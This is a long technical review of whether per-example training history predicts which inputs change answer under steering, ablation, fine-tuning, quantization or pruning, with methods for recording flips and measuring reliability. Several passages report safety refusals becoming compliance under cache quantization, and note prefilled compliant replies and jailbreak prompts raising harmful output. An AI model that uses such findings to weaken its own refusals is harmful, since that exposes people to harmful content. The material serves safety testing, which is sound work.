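# Can Training Dynamics Predict Which Inputs Flip Under Steering, Ablation or Fine-Tuning?

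## The question and the terms it needs

Engineers often alter a neural network after training. They compress it to run on cheaper hardware, train it further on new material (fine-tuning), switch off parts of it to study them (ablation), or push its internal signals toward a behaviour they want (steering). Any such change inside a trained model is an intervention. An intervention alters the model's answers to some inputs but not others. Each training example also has a history, which includes how early the model learned it, whether the model later forgot it, and how much the model depended on having seen it. The question is whether we can use that history to predict which answers an intervention will change.

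*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of Meta's language model Llama-2-70B-chat: the original, which stores each number in 16 bits, and two copies that use 8 and 4 bits. When asked what happens to a satellite's orbital radius and period when its speed decreases, the original answered correctly that both increase. The 8-bit copy answered that the radius shrinks, and the 4-bit copy was also wrong. When asked to put an earlier reply into JSON, a structured data format, and include only books published after 1980, the original and the 8-bit copy did so correctly, but the 4-bit copy listed books from 1954. Both copies' accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, stayed within 1% of the original's.

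The same pattern appears in larger counts. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested Clef, a model with 27 billion weights that Cloudflare built to choose among fixed options, and a 4-bit copy of it on 31,275 public questions. The two scores differed by six questions, but 436 of the copy's decisions were worse than the original's and nearly as many were better.

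### Inside the model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The model combines every input with the same weights, layer by layer, to produce intermediate results called activations, which vary with the input. It then produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer or, in a language model, for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

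Training reduces the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. For a language model, the loss on a text is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers usually save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Anyone who has the checkpoints can run them to see how the model would have answered at those points in training.

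A flip occurs when an intervention changes the model's answer to an input from one category to another. The margin, g, is the logit of the chosen answer minus the logit of the runner-up, and Δg is the change an intervention makes to that margin. The runner-up overtakes the chosen answer when g + Δg drops below zero. If the model gives two answers logits of 4.0 and 3.8 on one question, and 4.0 and 1.0 on another, an intervention that lowers both margins by 0.3 flips the first question but not the second. The first question is a fragile input, meaning one that flips under a small dose of a stated intervention. The dose is whatever sets the strength of the change, such as the number of bits removed or the length of the extra training.

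### The interventions

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while the model runs. It replaces the activation h at some layer with h + αv, where v is a direction that researchers have associated with a behaviour and α sets the strength. Often, v is the average activation on texts that show the behaviour minus the average on texts that do not.

Ablation means setting a neuron, an attention head (one of the units that move information between positions in a text) or a direction to zero to see what the model can no longer do. According to Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a behaviour that disappears under ablation shows that the missing part was necessary for it on the inputs tested, while a behaviour that appears under steering shows that the direction was sufficient in that context. Both methods can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use, so some flips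 may reflect general damage.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, which changes its weights, often all of them. The new data determine the direction of the change. Fine-tuning forgetting occurs when the model gets an example wrong that it got right before fine-tuning, or when its loss rises. A forgetting event, by contrast, is a switch from correct to incorrect during the original training.

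A layer computes roughly Wh + b, where h is its input and W and b are weights. Steering adds αv to the result, where v is a vector and α sets its strength. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this is the same as changing b, so steering, like fine-tuning, edits the weights. The steering edit is small and reversible.

Much of the available evidence comes from two engineering methods, pruning and quantization. Pruning permanently removes weights, so it closely resembles ablation. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, which slightly changes nearly all of them. Neither method targets a particular behaviour, but both are relevant here because they cause many flips, which seem to follow a general rule. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations were of nine kinds, including quantization,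 pruning, the removal of whole layers and random noise in the weights. Within a given model and body of text, all nine followed nearly the same curve linking the size of the disturbance to the number of changed token choices, with deviations of at most 5.5%. The number of flips depended on how many margins were close to zero, and most compression methods moved those margins much as random noise did.

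That is a good reason to read compression studies, but Felicio's result concerns only how many decisions change, and two methods could change the same number on quite different inputs. It is also weak evidence about interventions with a target. Random noise lowers margins about as often as it raises them, whereas a steering vector is chosen to push many inputs the same way, and the direction of fine-tuning depends on the new data. Small margins should matter for these interventions too, but so should the direction of the push, which a compression study cannot measure.

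### Models, behaviours and inputs

The claim that some things are more fragile than others can be about models, behaviours or single inputs, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Models differ in how much the same intervention affects them. In tests by Dutta and colleagues, one 4-bit method changed 12.8% of the MMLU answers that the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 chat model had right, and 5.0% of those that the 70-billion-weight version had right. The difference between sizes can depend on the 4-bit format. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that one format flipped 139 of 2,400 decisions in a 9-billion-weight model and 84 in the 27-billion-weight Clef, while another flipped 139 and 136. Steering scores can also shift with later training. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) reports them for successive stages of OLMo-3, an open model family. The score fell from 1.8 to 0.3 in the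 branch trained to follow instructions, and rose from 4.2 to 6.4, with a dip in between, in the branch trained to reason.

Some behaviours are easier to steer than others in the same model. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and had another model grade the results from 0 to 100. Personality traits averaged 90.8, and impersonations of public figures averaged 51.4. Some studies that compare behaviours use training history. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), steering toward anger and fear worked at earlier checkpoints than steering toward surprise, disgust or sadness. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows steering vectors through the training of Apertus-8B. Vectors from early checkpoints generally still worked on the finished chat version, but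 "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on it.

The question of this report is about single inputs. Even with one behaviour, one model and one steering vector, responses vary from input to input. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) covers 36 datasets and reports that between 3% and 50% of the samples in a dataset were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector moved them in the opposite direction to the one intended. A rate of 50% is informative about the behaviour, but someone who knows only that rate can't predict better than chance whether a given input will be anti-steerable.

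Mixing the levels can also make a predictor look better than it is. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward 150 concepts on the same 50 prompts. The range of strengths at which steering worked varied a lot between concepts and less between prompts. If a study pools inputs from many concepts, a predictor could therefore show a strong correlation mostly because it distinguishes the concepts. A fair test compares inputs within one behaviour, under one intervention at one dose.

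### Training examples and new inputs

Every training measure is defined, at least in principle, for examples in the training data. Most users and testers supply new inputs, for which some of these measures have no meaning.

Learning speed carries over best to inputs the model didn't train on. It is the share of training epochs (passes through the data) after which the model classifies the example correctly, and *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) defines it for both training and test examples. Computing it requires only running the saved checkpoints and knowing the right answer. EL2N, which measures how far the model's early predictions were from the true label, also carries over if someone kept the early checkpoints. Forgetting events, which are switches from correct to incorrect, carry over less well. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during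 Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), which introduced the measure, counts them on training examples. On a new input, one can count only the switches that show up between one saved checkpoint and the next.

The memorization score does not carry over to new inputs. It compares models trained with an example to models trained without it, so scoring a new input would require new training runs that include it. Researchers can estimate how much each training example influenced the output on a new input, but they cannot measure the new input's influence on itself, because it was not used in training.

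A measure calculated the same way for training examples and new inputs may still mean something different for each. If the model got a training example right only late in training, it may have memorized that example through repetition. It cannot have memorized a new input this way, so getting one right only late must result from what it learned from other examples. A correlation found on training examples therefore needs to be checked separately on new inputs.

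The calculation also depends on what developers release. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses the language models OLMo-2 and Pythia because their training data are public, so outsiders can check whether a given text was in the training set. Both models also come with intermediate checkpoints. A LessWrong post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, lists 39 such checkpoints, spaced every 1,000 steps at the start of training, then every 10,000, then every 100,000 up to step 900,000, with a few more from the later stages. An input could flip back and forth many times within one of the long gaps without being detected.

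### Why a safety tester would want to know

A tester may approve a model that its developer then compresses, fine-tunes or steers before release. Repeating every test after every change takes a lot of work, and average scores can hide the cases that matter. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) summarizes results from Hua and colleagues, who found across 50 quantized models that up to 21% of responses moved between biased and unbiased, and that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. Refusals of harmful requests also have margins. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies what happens when a model's working memory of a conversation is compressed, and models the disturbance as random noise with standard deviation σ. Under that assumption, a prompt has less than a 5% chance of flipping if its margin exceeds 1.65σ, and more than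 a 25% chance if its margin is under 0.67σ. A tester who could sort prompts this way would know which to retest first. But the margin comes from the finished model, so training history is useful only if it finds fragile inputs that the margin misses, or finds them with less work.

### How direct the evidence is

Most studies test one measure against one intervention. *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* relates learning speed to what a model forgets when it trains on further tasks. In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), researchers trained the language model Phi-1.5 for 100 epochs and sorted its examples by whether the model had come to generalize on them early. They then applied unlearning, a form of further training meant to erase chosen examples, and it worked better on the early group. This experiment is close to the report's question because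 it tests a per-example measure against a weight change in a language model, but developers normally train such models with far fewer than 100 passes over the same data.

Other work relates training to later interventions without predicting which inputs will flip. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces influences during the training of Pythia models and uses them to choose which weights to ablate. Late in training, removing about 0.002% of the parameters was enough to stop the model reproducing the memorized sequences in the sample, while the loss on control text rose by less than 0.1. However, the researchers picked the inputs beforehand rather than predicting them from the training record. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that a model retains material better under later fine-tuning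 if some of it was mixed into pretraining, but it compares datasets rather than individual inputs.

The predictors for steering come from the finished model. Fan and colleagues used activations from the first few generated tokens to forecast whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. Their classifier scored about 0.8 on concepts it had trained on and about 0.72 on new ones, where 1 is perfect. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how well a concept could be decoded from a model's intermediate activations using the model's own output layer. Across 24 families of concepts, this measure had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering success. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better where activations for and against a behaviour are further apart. Bas and Novak found no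 such relation across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045), so even these predictors are not settled.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether training measures predict which inputs flip under steering in a language model. Some steering studies compare inputs, but those that use training checkpoints compare behaviours instead.

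## Recording flips and checking that they repeat

To test whether training history predicts flips, researchers need two numbers for each input, the training measure and a record of what the intervention did. They can record the intervention's effect in several ways, and their choice affects which predictors appear to work.

### Three ways to record the outcome

The simplest method is to record whether the answer changed category, which is the change a user would notice. This doesn't distinguish an answer that nearly changed from one that did not move at all, and it gives few examples to learn from when flips are rare. If 5% of 400 inputs flip, there are only 20. Most flips also come from answers that were already close to changing. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), which covers quantized reward models (models that score replies), at least 88.9% of flips in every setting had margins within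 two standard deviations of the quantization noise.

A second option is the change in logit difference. The researcher picks two answers, subtracts one logit from the other before and after the intervention, and records how far the difference moved. This gives a number for every input, including those that did not flip. Steerability is this number divided by the steering strength. The measure doesn't show whether the behaviour changed, since the difference can fall a lot and still be well above zero. It also misses cases where a third answer overtakes both chosen answers, and for a free-text reply it usually covers only one token.

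The third option is to record the dose needed to flip the input, such as the smallest number of neurons removed or the lowest steering strength. This comes closest to the definition of a fragile input, but it takes many runs per input, and an input that never flips in the tested range gives only a lower bound. It also relies on an input staying flipped as the dose rises, which does not always happen. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B refused 515 of 520 harmful requests when its cache, which stores the model's working memory of a conversation, was at full precision. With the cache at 4 bits, 465 of those refusals became compliance. At 3 bits, which is a higher dose, only 415 did, so at least 50 requests flipped at 4 bits but not at 3. The rules for the study's human annotators counted garbled text as refusal, so some of these requests may have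 produced broken output at 3 bits rather than real refusals.

### Level accuracy, changed answers

Dutta and colleagues made the yes-or-no flip a standard way to judge compressed language models and showed how widespread flips were. Felicio notes that Xu and colleagues had already defined a similar measure, label loyalty, for compressed BERT models in 2021. The table gives Dutta and colleagues' results for one 4-bit method on five chat models from the Llama-2 and Yi families. Each range shows the lowest and highest values among the five models.

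| Test | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | −2.07 to −0.78 | 5.65 to 10.90 |
| Winogrande | Deciding what a pronoun refers to | −1.73 to +0.47 | 5.84 to 10.97 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting a passage's last word | −2.36 to +0.19 | 4.85 to 10.54 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | −0.94 to +0.68 | 5.03 to 9.30 |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | −1.13 to +0.25 | 3.96 to 7.62 |
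| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | −1.52 to +0.05 | 3.75 to 6.69 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | −1.56 to −0.51 | 2.80 to 5.51 |

Tests that were easier for the models generally had fewer flips, including tests with written answers. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the same method flipped about 18% of answers in two versions of Llama-2-70B, while accuracy fell by 2.1 points in one and rose by 0.9 in the other. On the easier trivia test TriviaQA, it flipped 4% to 5%. Noise in the testing probably explains few of these flips, because a gentler 8-bit method flipped only 0.3% to 1.4% of MMLU answers.

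These counts include answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but not from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues left out the last group because two models rarely produce identical wrong text on open-ended tasks, and because users may care less about such changes. Including that group would raise the MMLU count by 43%.

With Llama-2-70B-chat, for example, accuracy stayed nearly level because newly correct answers offset most of the newly wrong ones. Out of every 100 MMLU questions, the original answered about 63 correctly. The 4-bit copy got about 3.2 of those wrong, but correctly answered about 2.4 that the original had missed. On about 2.4 others, it replaced one wrong answer with another. Wrong answers were more than twice as likely to change as right ones (13.2% against 5.0%), but there were fewer of them, and about half of those that changed became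 correct.

The difference in rates is a good reason to count the two directions separately. Suppose a researcher pools all flips and finds that examples learned late flip more often. Models often still get such examples wrong at the end of training, and wrong answers change more often. The training measure might then predict only which answers were wrong, which the researcher can already find from the answer key. A fairer approach is to test whether the measure predicts which of the model's correct answers become wrong, and to run a separate test on the inputs it originally got wrong.

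### Refusals that become compliance

For safety prompts, the direction of the flips matters more than their total number. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* uses the conditional flip rate, which is the share of requests refused by the original model that the altered model complied with. Requests that the original model complied with are excluded, so they don't dilute the rate.

The overall refusal rate can stay nearly the same even when many individual responses flip. Mistral-7B refused 63.1% of the 520 requests with a full-precision cache and 63.5% with a 3-bit cache. With the 3-bit cache, however, it complied with 17.1% of the requests it had originally refused, about 56 in total, and refused about 58 others that it had originally complied with.

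The study puts a Wilson interval around each rate. If p is the share of n refusals that flipped, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With a 4-bit cache, 50 of Mistral-7B's 328 refusals flipped, or 15.2%, with a Wilson interval from 11.8% to 19.5%. (The study's appendix gives the formula for the similar Agresti–Coull interval, but the reported numbers match Wilson's.) The Wilson interval is most useful when flips are rare. For example, Mistral-Small-24B had no flips among 510 refusals at 4 bits. The textbook interval would run from zero to zero, as if flips were impossible, but the Wilson interval runs up to 0.7%.

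The interval covers only random variation in which prompts were chosen for the test. It does not cover mistakes by the classifier that labels replies as refusals, or the chance that the same prompts would give different results on another run. The classifier's labels matched human labels for 94% of the 200 replies checked. Using the human labels instead changed Mistral-7B's rate only from 15.2% to 15.5%.

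### Rounding error against random error

Even a reliable flip rate does not show that the flips came from anything particular about the intervention, because any other change of the same size might have caused as many. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights.

Two of the models changed their behaviour at 4 bits. In one test, researchers wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for the model, which can make it more likely to comply. Qwen2.5-3B then produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests at 4 bits, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B did not change in that test, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusals) fell from 45.0% to 34.8% when it wrote the whole reply itself.

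Kaya then built altered models that matched the size of the 4-bit error but not its pattern. If W is a matrix of weights and E is its rounding error, the 4-bit model is W + E. One control was the mirror image, W − E. Three others shuffled the errors within small groups of weights, and three more replaced them with random noise scaled to the same size in each row. The six sets of shuffled and random errors shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 0.4 points on average, compared with 6.2 for the real error, and Llama-3.2-3B by −1.1 points, compared with −10.3. The mirror images shifted both models in the opposite direction to the real error, though neither shift was significant on its own. Behaviour changed almost linearly as Kaya scaled E from −1 to 2 times its original size.

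The specific rounding error therefore determined the direction of both shifts. This is compatible with Felicio's comparison of compression with random noise, which concerns only how many decisions change. In Llama-3.2-3B, individual random controls ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so a study with only one could have reached very different conclusions depending on which control it used.

The same experiment gives less support to lists of flipped prompts. An 8-bit copy, whose overall rates did not change significantly, still changed the label on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts in the first test. The 4-bit copies changed the label on 8.0% to 18.5%. Kaya concludes that a changed label on one prompt is not evidence that quantization had an effect. This is a serious problem for predicting flips on individual inputs, because many of the recorded flips may have little to do with the intervention.

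### Repeating the intervention

To check whether flips repeat, researchers can apply the same intervention to the same model again, which shows whether the recorded flips are stable. They can also repeat the whole training run, which shows whether an example is fragile across runs or only in one trained model.

An intervention such as quantization gives the same weights every time, but the model's answers can still change between runs because most language models in use pick each token at random according to its probability (sampled decoding). Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. In Kaya's tests, greedy reruns of unaltered models gave identical text every time. With sampling, two runs of the same unaltered Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy disagreed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%.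 With one sampled reply per prompt, nearly all of the apparent flips in Llama-3.2-3B could have occurred with no intervention.

Comparing single replies also records more false flips on prompts where the model is uncertain. If the unaltered model complies with a request with probability p, two of its replies disagree with probability 2p(1−p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 10% when p is 0.05. A training measure that identifies uncertain prompts would seem to predict these flips, even though nobody had changed the model.

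Greedy decoding removes this source of noise but can make an answer look more settled than it is. Only 7% to 35% of the replies from Kaya's 8-bit copies matched the original models' replies word for word, because a tiny change in the weights can alter one early token and everything after it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports identical greedy results for three random seeds, but this is expected because a seed only affects a program's random choices and greedy decoding makes none. A more informative check in the paper used sampling on four models, and each model's average flip rate stayed within 5 points of its greedy rate. This is evidence that the flip rates repeat, but it doesn't show that the same prompts flip each time.

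The software and settings used to run a model can also change its decisions. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured how many of 2,400 decisions flipped with the weights unchanged. Restarting one serving program (the software that runs the model) flipped none. Restarting another with identical settings flipped between 0 and 22, depending on the model and number format. Changing the program, the number of requests processed together or a low-level computing routine flipped between 6 and 16. For comparison, the mildest 8-bit method flipped 21 decisions in the smaller model and 25 in the larger. Researchers studying such a mild intervention could easily mistake flips caused by a restart for an effect of the intervention.

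Larger drifts also occur. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, the unaltered Qwen-2.5-7B passed 69.5% of a set of instruction-following prompts in one session and 64.0% in another. The flip rate for a 7-bit cache was 59.6% against the first session's baseline and 56.4% against the second's.

### Repeating the training run

A flip that repeats on one model may still be an accident of that model's training. Another run with different random initial weights or a different data order may leave different examples close to flipping. This is why some pruning studies compare populations of pruned and unpruned networks to find the images whose most common predicted label changes (pruning-identified exemplars).

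Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, measured how much one kind of fragility repeats across training runs. They fine-tuned two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small, on retinal scans and on photographs of 200 bird species. After every epoch, they recorded whether the model classified each training image correctly. They repeated the training on the same images with ten seeds. Changing the seed changed the starting weights of the new output layer, the random image distortions and the order of the data.

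Each image received a score, λ, for how quickly the model misclassified it again after first getting it right. The rank correlation between two runs is 1 if the images are in the same order in both and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On the scans, it averaged 0.45 for ResNet-18 and 0.59 for DeiT-Small. On the bird images, it averaged 0.44 and 0.37, respectively. The orders were well above chance in similarity but still varied considerably between runs.

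Agreement between the two architectures was lower, at 0.30 on the scans and 0.19 on the birds. The 10% of scans with the highest scores in one architecture included about 45% of the top 10% in the other, compared with 10% expected by chance. For the birds, the overlap was about 25%. DeiT-Small trained for fewer epochs, which might have caused some of the disagreement, but the gap remained with every run cut to the same length. The two architectures also used different batch sizes on the birds, so architecture may not fully explain the disagreement there.

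These results show how well a training measure repeats. They cover lapses on training images during fine-tuning, not answers the model had before fine-tuning and then lost, or flips caused by a later intervention. The score, λ, is also crude. It is based on the assumption that the model gradually loses an image, but only 0.1% to 0.8% of images followed that pattern. Most never lapsed, and nearly all the rest lapsed and recovered, so λ mainly separates images that lapse from images that don't.

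Daga and Ramu also found an error in their earlier analysis that others could easily make. They had matched images between runs by position in the training list, but each run had a different list. The correlations were between 0.002 and 0.137, which seemed to show that forgetting was random. Matching images from the same runs by file name gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.53.

### The ceiling set by unreliable measurement

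Unreliable measurements weaken any correlation between a training measure and flips, and the size of the effect is easy to derive. Let X be the measured training score of an input and Y its measured fragility. Suppose each is a stable true value plus an error:

X = T + e and Y = U + f.

Assume that the errors e and f are unrelated to the true values and to each other. Then X and Y vary together only because T and U do, so cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U). The errors still add to the spread of X and Y. The reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from the true value, r_X = var(T)/var(X), and likewise r_Y = var(U)/var(Y). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

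corr(X, Y) = corr(T, U) × √(r_X × r_Y).

Two repeats of the same measurement share T but not e, so the correlation between them estimates r_X. Daga and Ramu's result for ResNet-18 on the scans suggests a reliability of about 0.45 for a score from one training run. If the flip record has a reliability of 0.8, the multiplier is √(0.45 × 0.8) = 0.6. A true correlation of 0.7 would then appear as 0.42, and a perfect correlation as 0.6.

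A reliability of 0.8 may be too high for safety prompts with one sampled reply each. About 31% of Llama-3.2-3B's greedy replies in Kaya's first test were harmful. If the share is similar under sampling, two runs of the unaltered model that disagree on 18.9% of prompts have harmfulness labels that correlate at about 0.55. A flip depends on two of these labels, so it will usually be even less reliable.

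Averaging k equally good repeats gives a reliability of kr/(1 + (k−1)r), where r is the reliability of one repeat. Averaging four training runs would therefore raise reliability from 0.45 to 0.77, and the true correlation of 0.7 would then appear as 0.55. These formulas are exact only for ordinary correlations, and approximate for rank correlations and yes-or-no flips.

The right value of r_X also depends on what the researcher wants to predict. The reliability of 0.45 is measured across training runs, so it counts everything peculiar to one run as error. That is right if the claim is that some examples are fragile in any model. If the claim is about one particular model, the peculiarities of its training may be what makes certain inputs fragile in it. The errors in the two measures are then related, and the observed correlation can exceed the ceiling. For a claim about one model, r_X should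 reflect only noise in measuring that run, such as gaps between checkpoints.

### A recording procedure

1. Before changing anything, run the unaltered model at least twice, restarting the software in between. Keep the program, batch size and hardware the same throughout. Save every answer that changes, with its input's identifier, as the record of flips that occur with no intervention.
2. Run the original and the altered model once with greedy decoding. Count right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips separately, or refusal-to-compliance and the reverse, each as a share of the inputs that could have flipped that way. Save the logits where possible.
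3. Run both models again with sampled decoding, several times per input, and compare how often each gives the answer in question. Ten replies from each model leave a standard error of up to 0.22 on the difference for one input, and fifty leave up to 0.10.
4. Repeat any part of the intervention that involves chance, such as the choice of examples used to build a steering vector. Correlate the results across repeats to estimate the reliability of the flip record.
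5. Apply several random interventions of the same size: random directions for steering, random neurons for ablation, shuffled errors for quantization. An input that flips under most of them is fragile in general, while one that flips only under the real intervention is responding to something specific in it.
6. If the claim is about examples rather than one model, repeat the training with new seeds and match inputs by identifier, not by position.

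## Computing learning speed, forgetting, memorization and influence for each example

Some training measures come from an ordinary training log, while others take thousands of extra training runs.

### Right and wrong answers over the epochs

Suppose a classifier trains for E epochs. Let c₁ be 1 if it classifies an example correctly at the end of the first epoch and 0 if it does not, and define c₂ to c_E in the same way. Learning speed is the average of these values:

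learning speed = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_E) / E.

A forgetting event is a 1 followed directly by a 0:

forgetting events = the number of epochs e with c_e = 1 and c_(e+1) = 0.

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, added two finer measures based on p_e, the probability that the model gives to the true label after epoch e. Confidence is the average of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation:

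confidence μ = (p₁ + … + p_E) / E

variability σ = √(((p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²) / E).

The table gives all four measures for three examples over five epochs. The last two columns use a probability of 0.9 when the model is right and 0.1 when it is wrong.

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Learning speed | Forgetting events | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
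| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

C is harder than B by learning speed, but B is harder by forgetting events, because the model forgot B once and never forgot C. Their variability is the same, because three values of 0.9 and two of 0.1 have the same spread as two of 0.9 and three of 0.1. Finding no link between flips and one of these measures therefore does not rule out a link with another.

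An example that the model gets wrong at every epoch has zero forgetting events, just like A. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* ranks such examples as if they were forgotten infinitely often; otherwise, the hardest examples would rank among the easiest.

All four measures require a log of the predicted label and the true label's probability for every example at every epoch. Producing the log takes one extra pass through the data per epoch, with no weight updates. Forgetting can happen at any update, but checking every example after every update would take far too much compute. The forgetting study recorded each prediction only when the example came up in training. A model can forget an example and relearn it between two appearances, so the study's counts are lower bounds.

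These measures are fairly consistent across training runs. Forgetting counts had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs with different seeds. Swayamdipta and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.75 for confidence and variability on Winogrande, the pronoun test. Both figures are higher than the 0.37 to 0.59 that Daga and Ramu found for their score, λ, although the data, models and type of correlation differ.

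The yes-or-no measures work badly when training is short. Learning speed can take only E + 1 values, so three epochs of fine-tuning sort all the examples into four groups. Forgetting events may be very rare in a pretrained model. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (Tänzer, Ruder and Rei, 2021) compares several models trained to find names in text. An older bi-LSTM network forgot 78% of the examples it had learned at least once, while the pretrained language model BERT forgot 3% and the same design without pretraining forgot 10%. On a biomedical dataset, pretrained BERT forgot 17%. In a fine-tuned language model, nearly every example may therefore have a forgetting count of zero.

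Wrong labels cause a different problem. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that examples with low confidence and low variability were often mislabeled. When the forgetting study randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the relabeled images were among the most forgotten. If a label is wrong, an intervention that moves the model's answer away from it may restore the sensible answer. If a flip study counts such changes as damage, slow learning will predict damage partly because of labeling errors.

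### Errors early in training

EL2N is available after only a few epochs. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as the expected length of the error vector:

EL2N = E‖p − y‖,

where p lists the model's probabilities for the possible labels and y has a 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest. The E stands for an average over training runs. If a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct, the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its length is √0.14, or about 0.37. The score is 0 for a perfect prediction and at most √2.

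Each update moves the weights along the gradient of the loss, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The length of one example's gradient limits how much that example can affect the loss on any other example in that update. Paul and colleagues call the expected length of this gradient the GraNd score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is exactly p − y. If the gradients of the different logits are roughly at right angles to one another and similar in size, the length of p − y approximates the length of the whole gradient well, and it takes much less computation.

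Paul and colleagues averaged EL2N scores over ten training runs. Removing the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest scores did not lower the accuracy of new models trained on the rest. Scores from a single run worked less well, so the method requires ten partial training runs, with one early checkpoint saved from each. Averaging also removes effects specific to each network, so EL2N is better suited to claims about examples in general than to predictions for one model.

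The first version of the paper also reported that GraNd scores worked before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, could not reproduce this and found a bug in the Flax library. The corrected paper reports that scores from untrained networks perform poorly.

### Training with and without the example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorization score of a training example i as follows:

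mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i).

The probabilities are taken over training runs with different random choices. If 95% of models classify an example correctly after training on it, and 30% do so without training on it, the score is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. An example that 95% of models get right either way scores 0, because the rest of the data was enough to learn it. An example that only 10% get right either way also scores 0, so a low score does not always mean an example is easy.

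The direct method is to train many models without each example in turn. For 50,000 examples, getting the standard error below 0.1 this way takes millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so every model counts toward every example's score, whether or not it trained on that example. They trained 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for the larger ImageNet. About 2,800 of the 4,000 models trained on a given example and 1,200 did not, which would give the score of 0.65 a standard error of about 0.014. With 100 models, it would be about 0.09.

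This method works without any checkpoints, using only a record of which examples each model trained on and which it got right. It still requires training far too many models to be practical for a large language model. Feldman and Zhang tried to avoid this by training one network on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset, but the resulting scores did not detect memorized examples at all.

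*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a high memorization score with a photo of a cat labeled "chair". A model can learn to give this photo that label only by training on the photo itself. Unusual but correctly labeled examples also score high. In ImageNet, about 32% of examples had scores of at least 0.3.

### Influence on another example

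The same comparison works for two different examples. Feldman and Zhang measured how much including training image i raised the accuracy on test image j:

infl(i, j) = P(correct on j after training with i) − P(correct on j after training without i).

In ImageNet, they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. Such test images seem like good candidates for fragile inputs, since so little of the training data supports the right answer, but the study did not test this by altering the trained models.

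Influence functions estimate this kind of effect without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to machine learning from statistics. Let L(z) be the loss on an example z and ∇L(z) its gradient. Suppose example i counts slightly more in training, by an amount ε. The trained weights θ then move at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(i).

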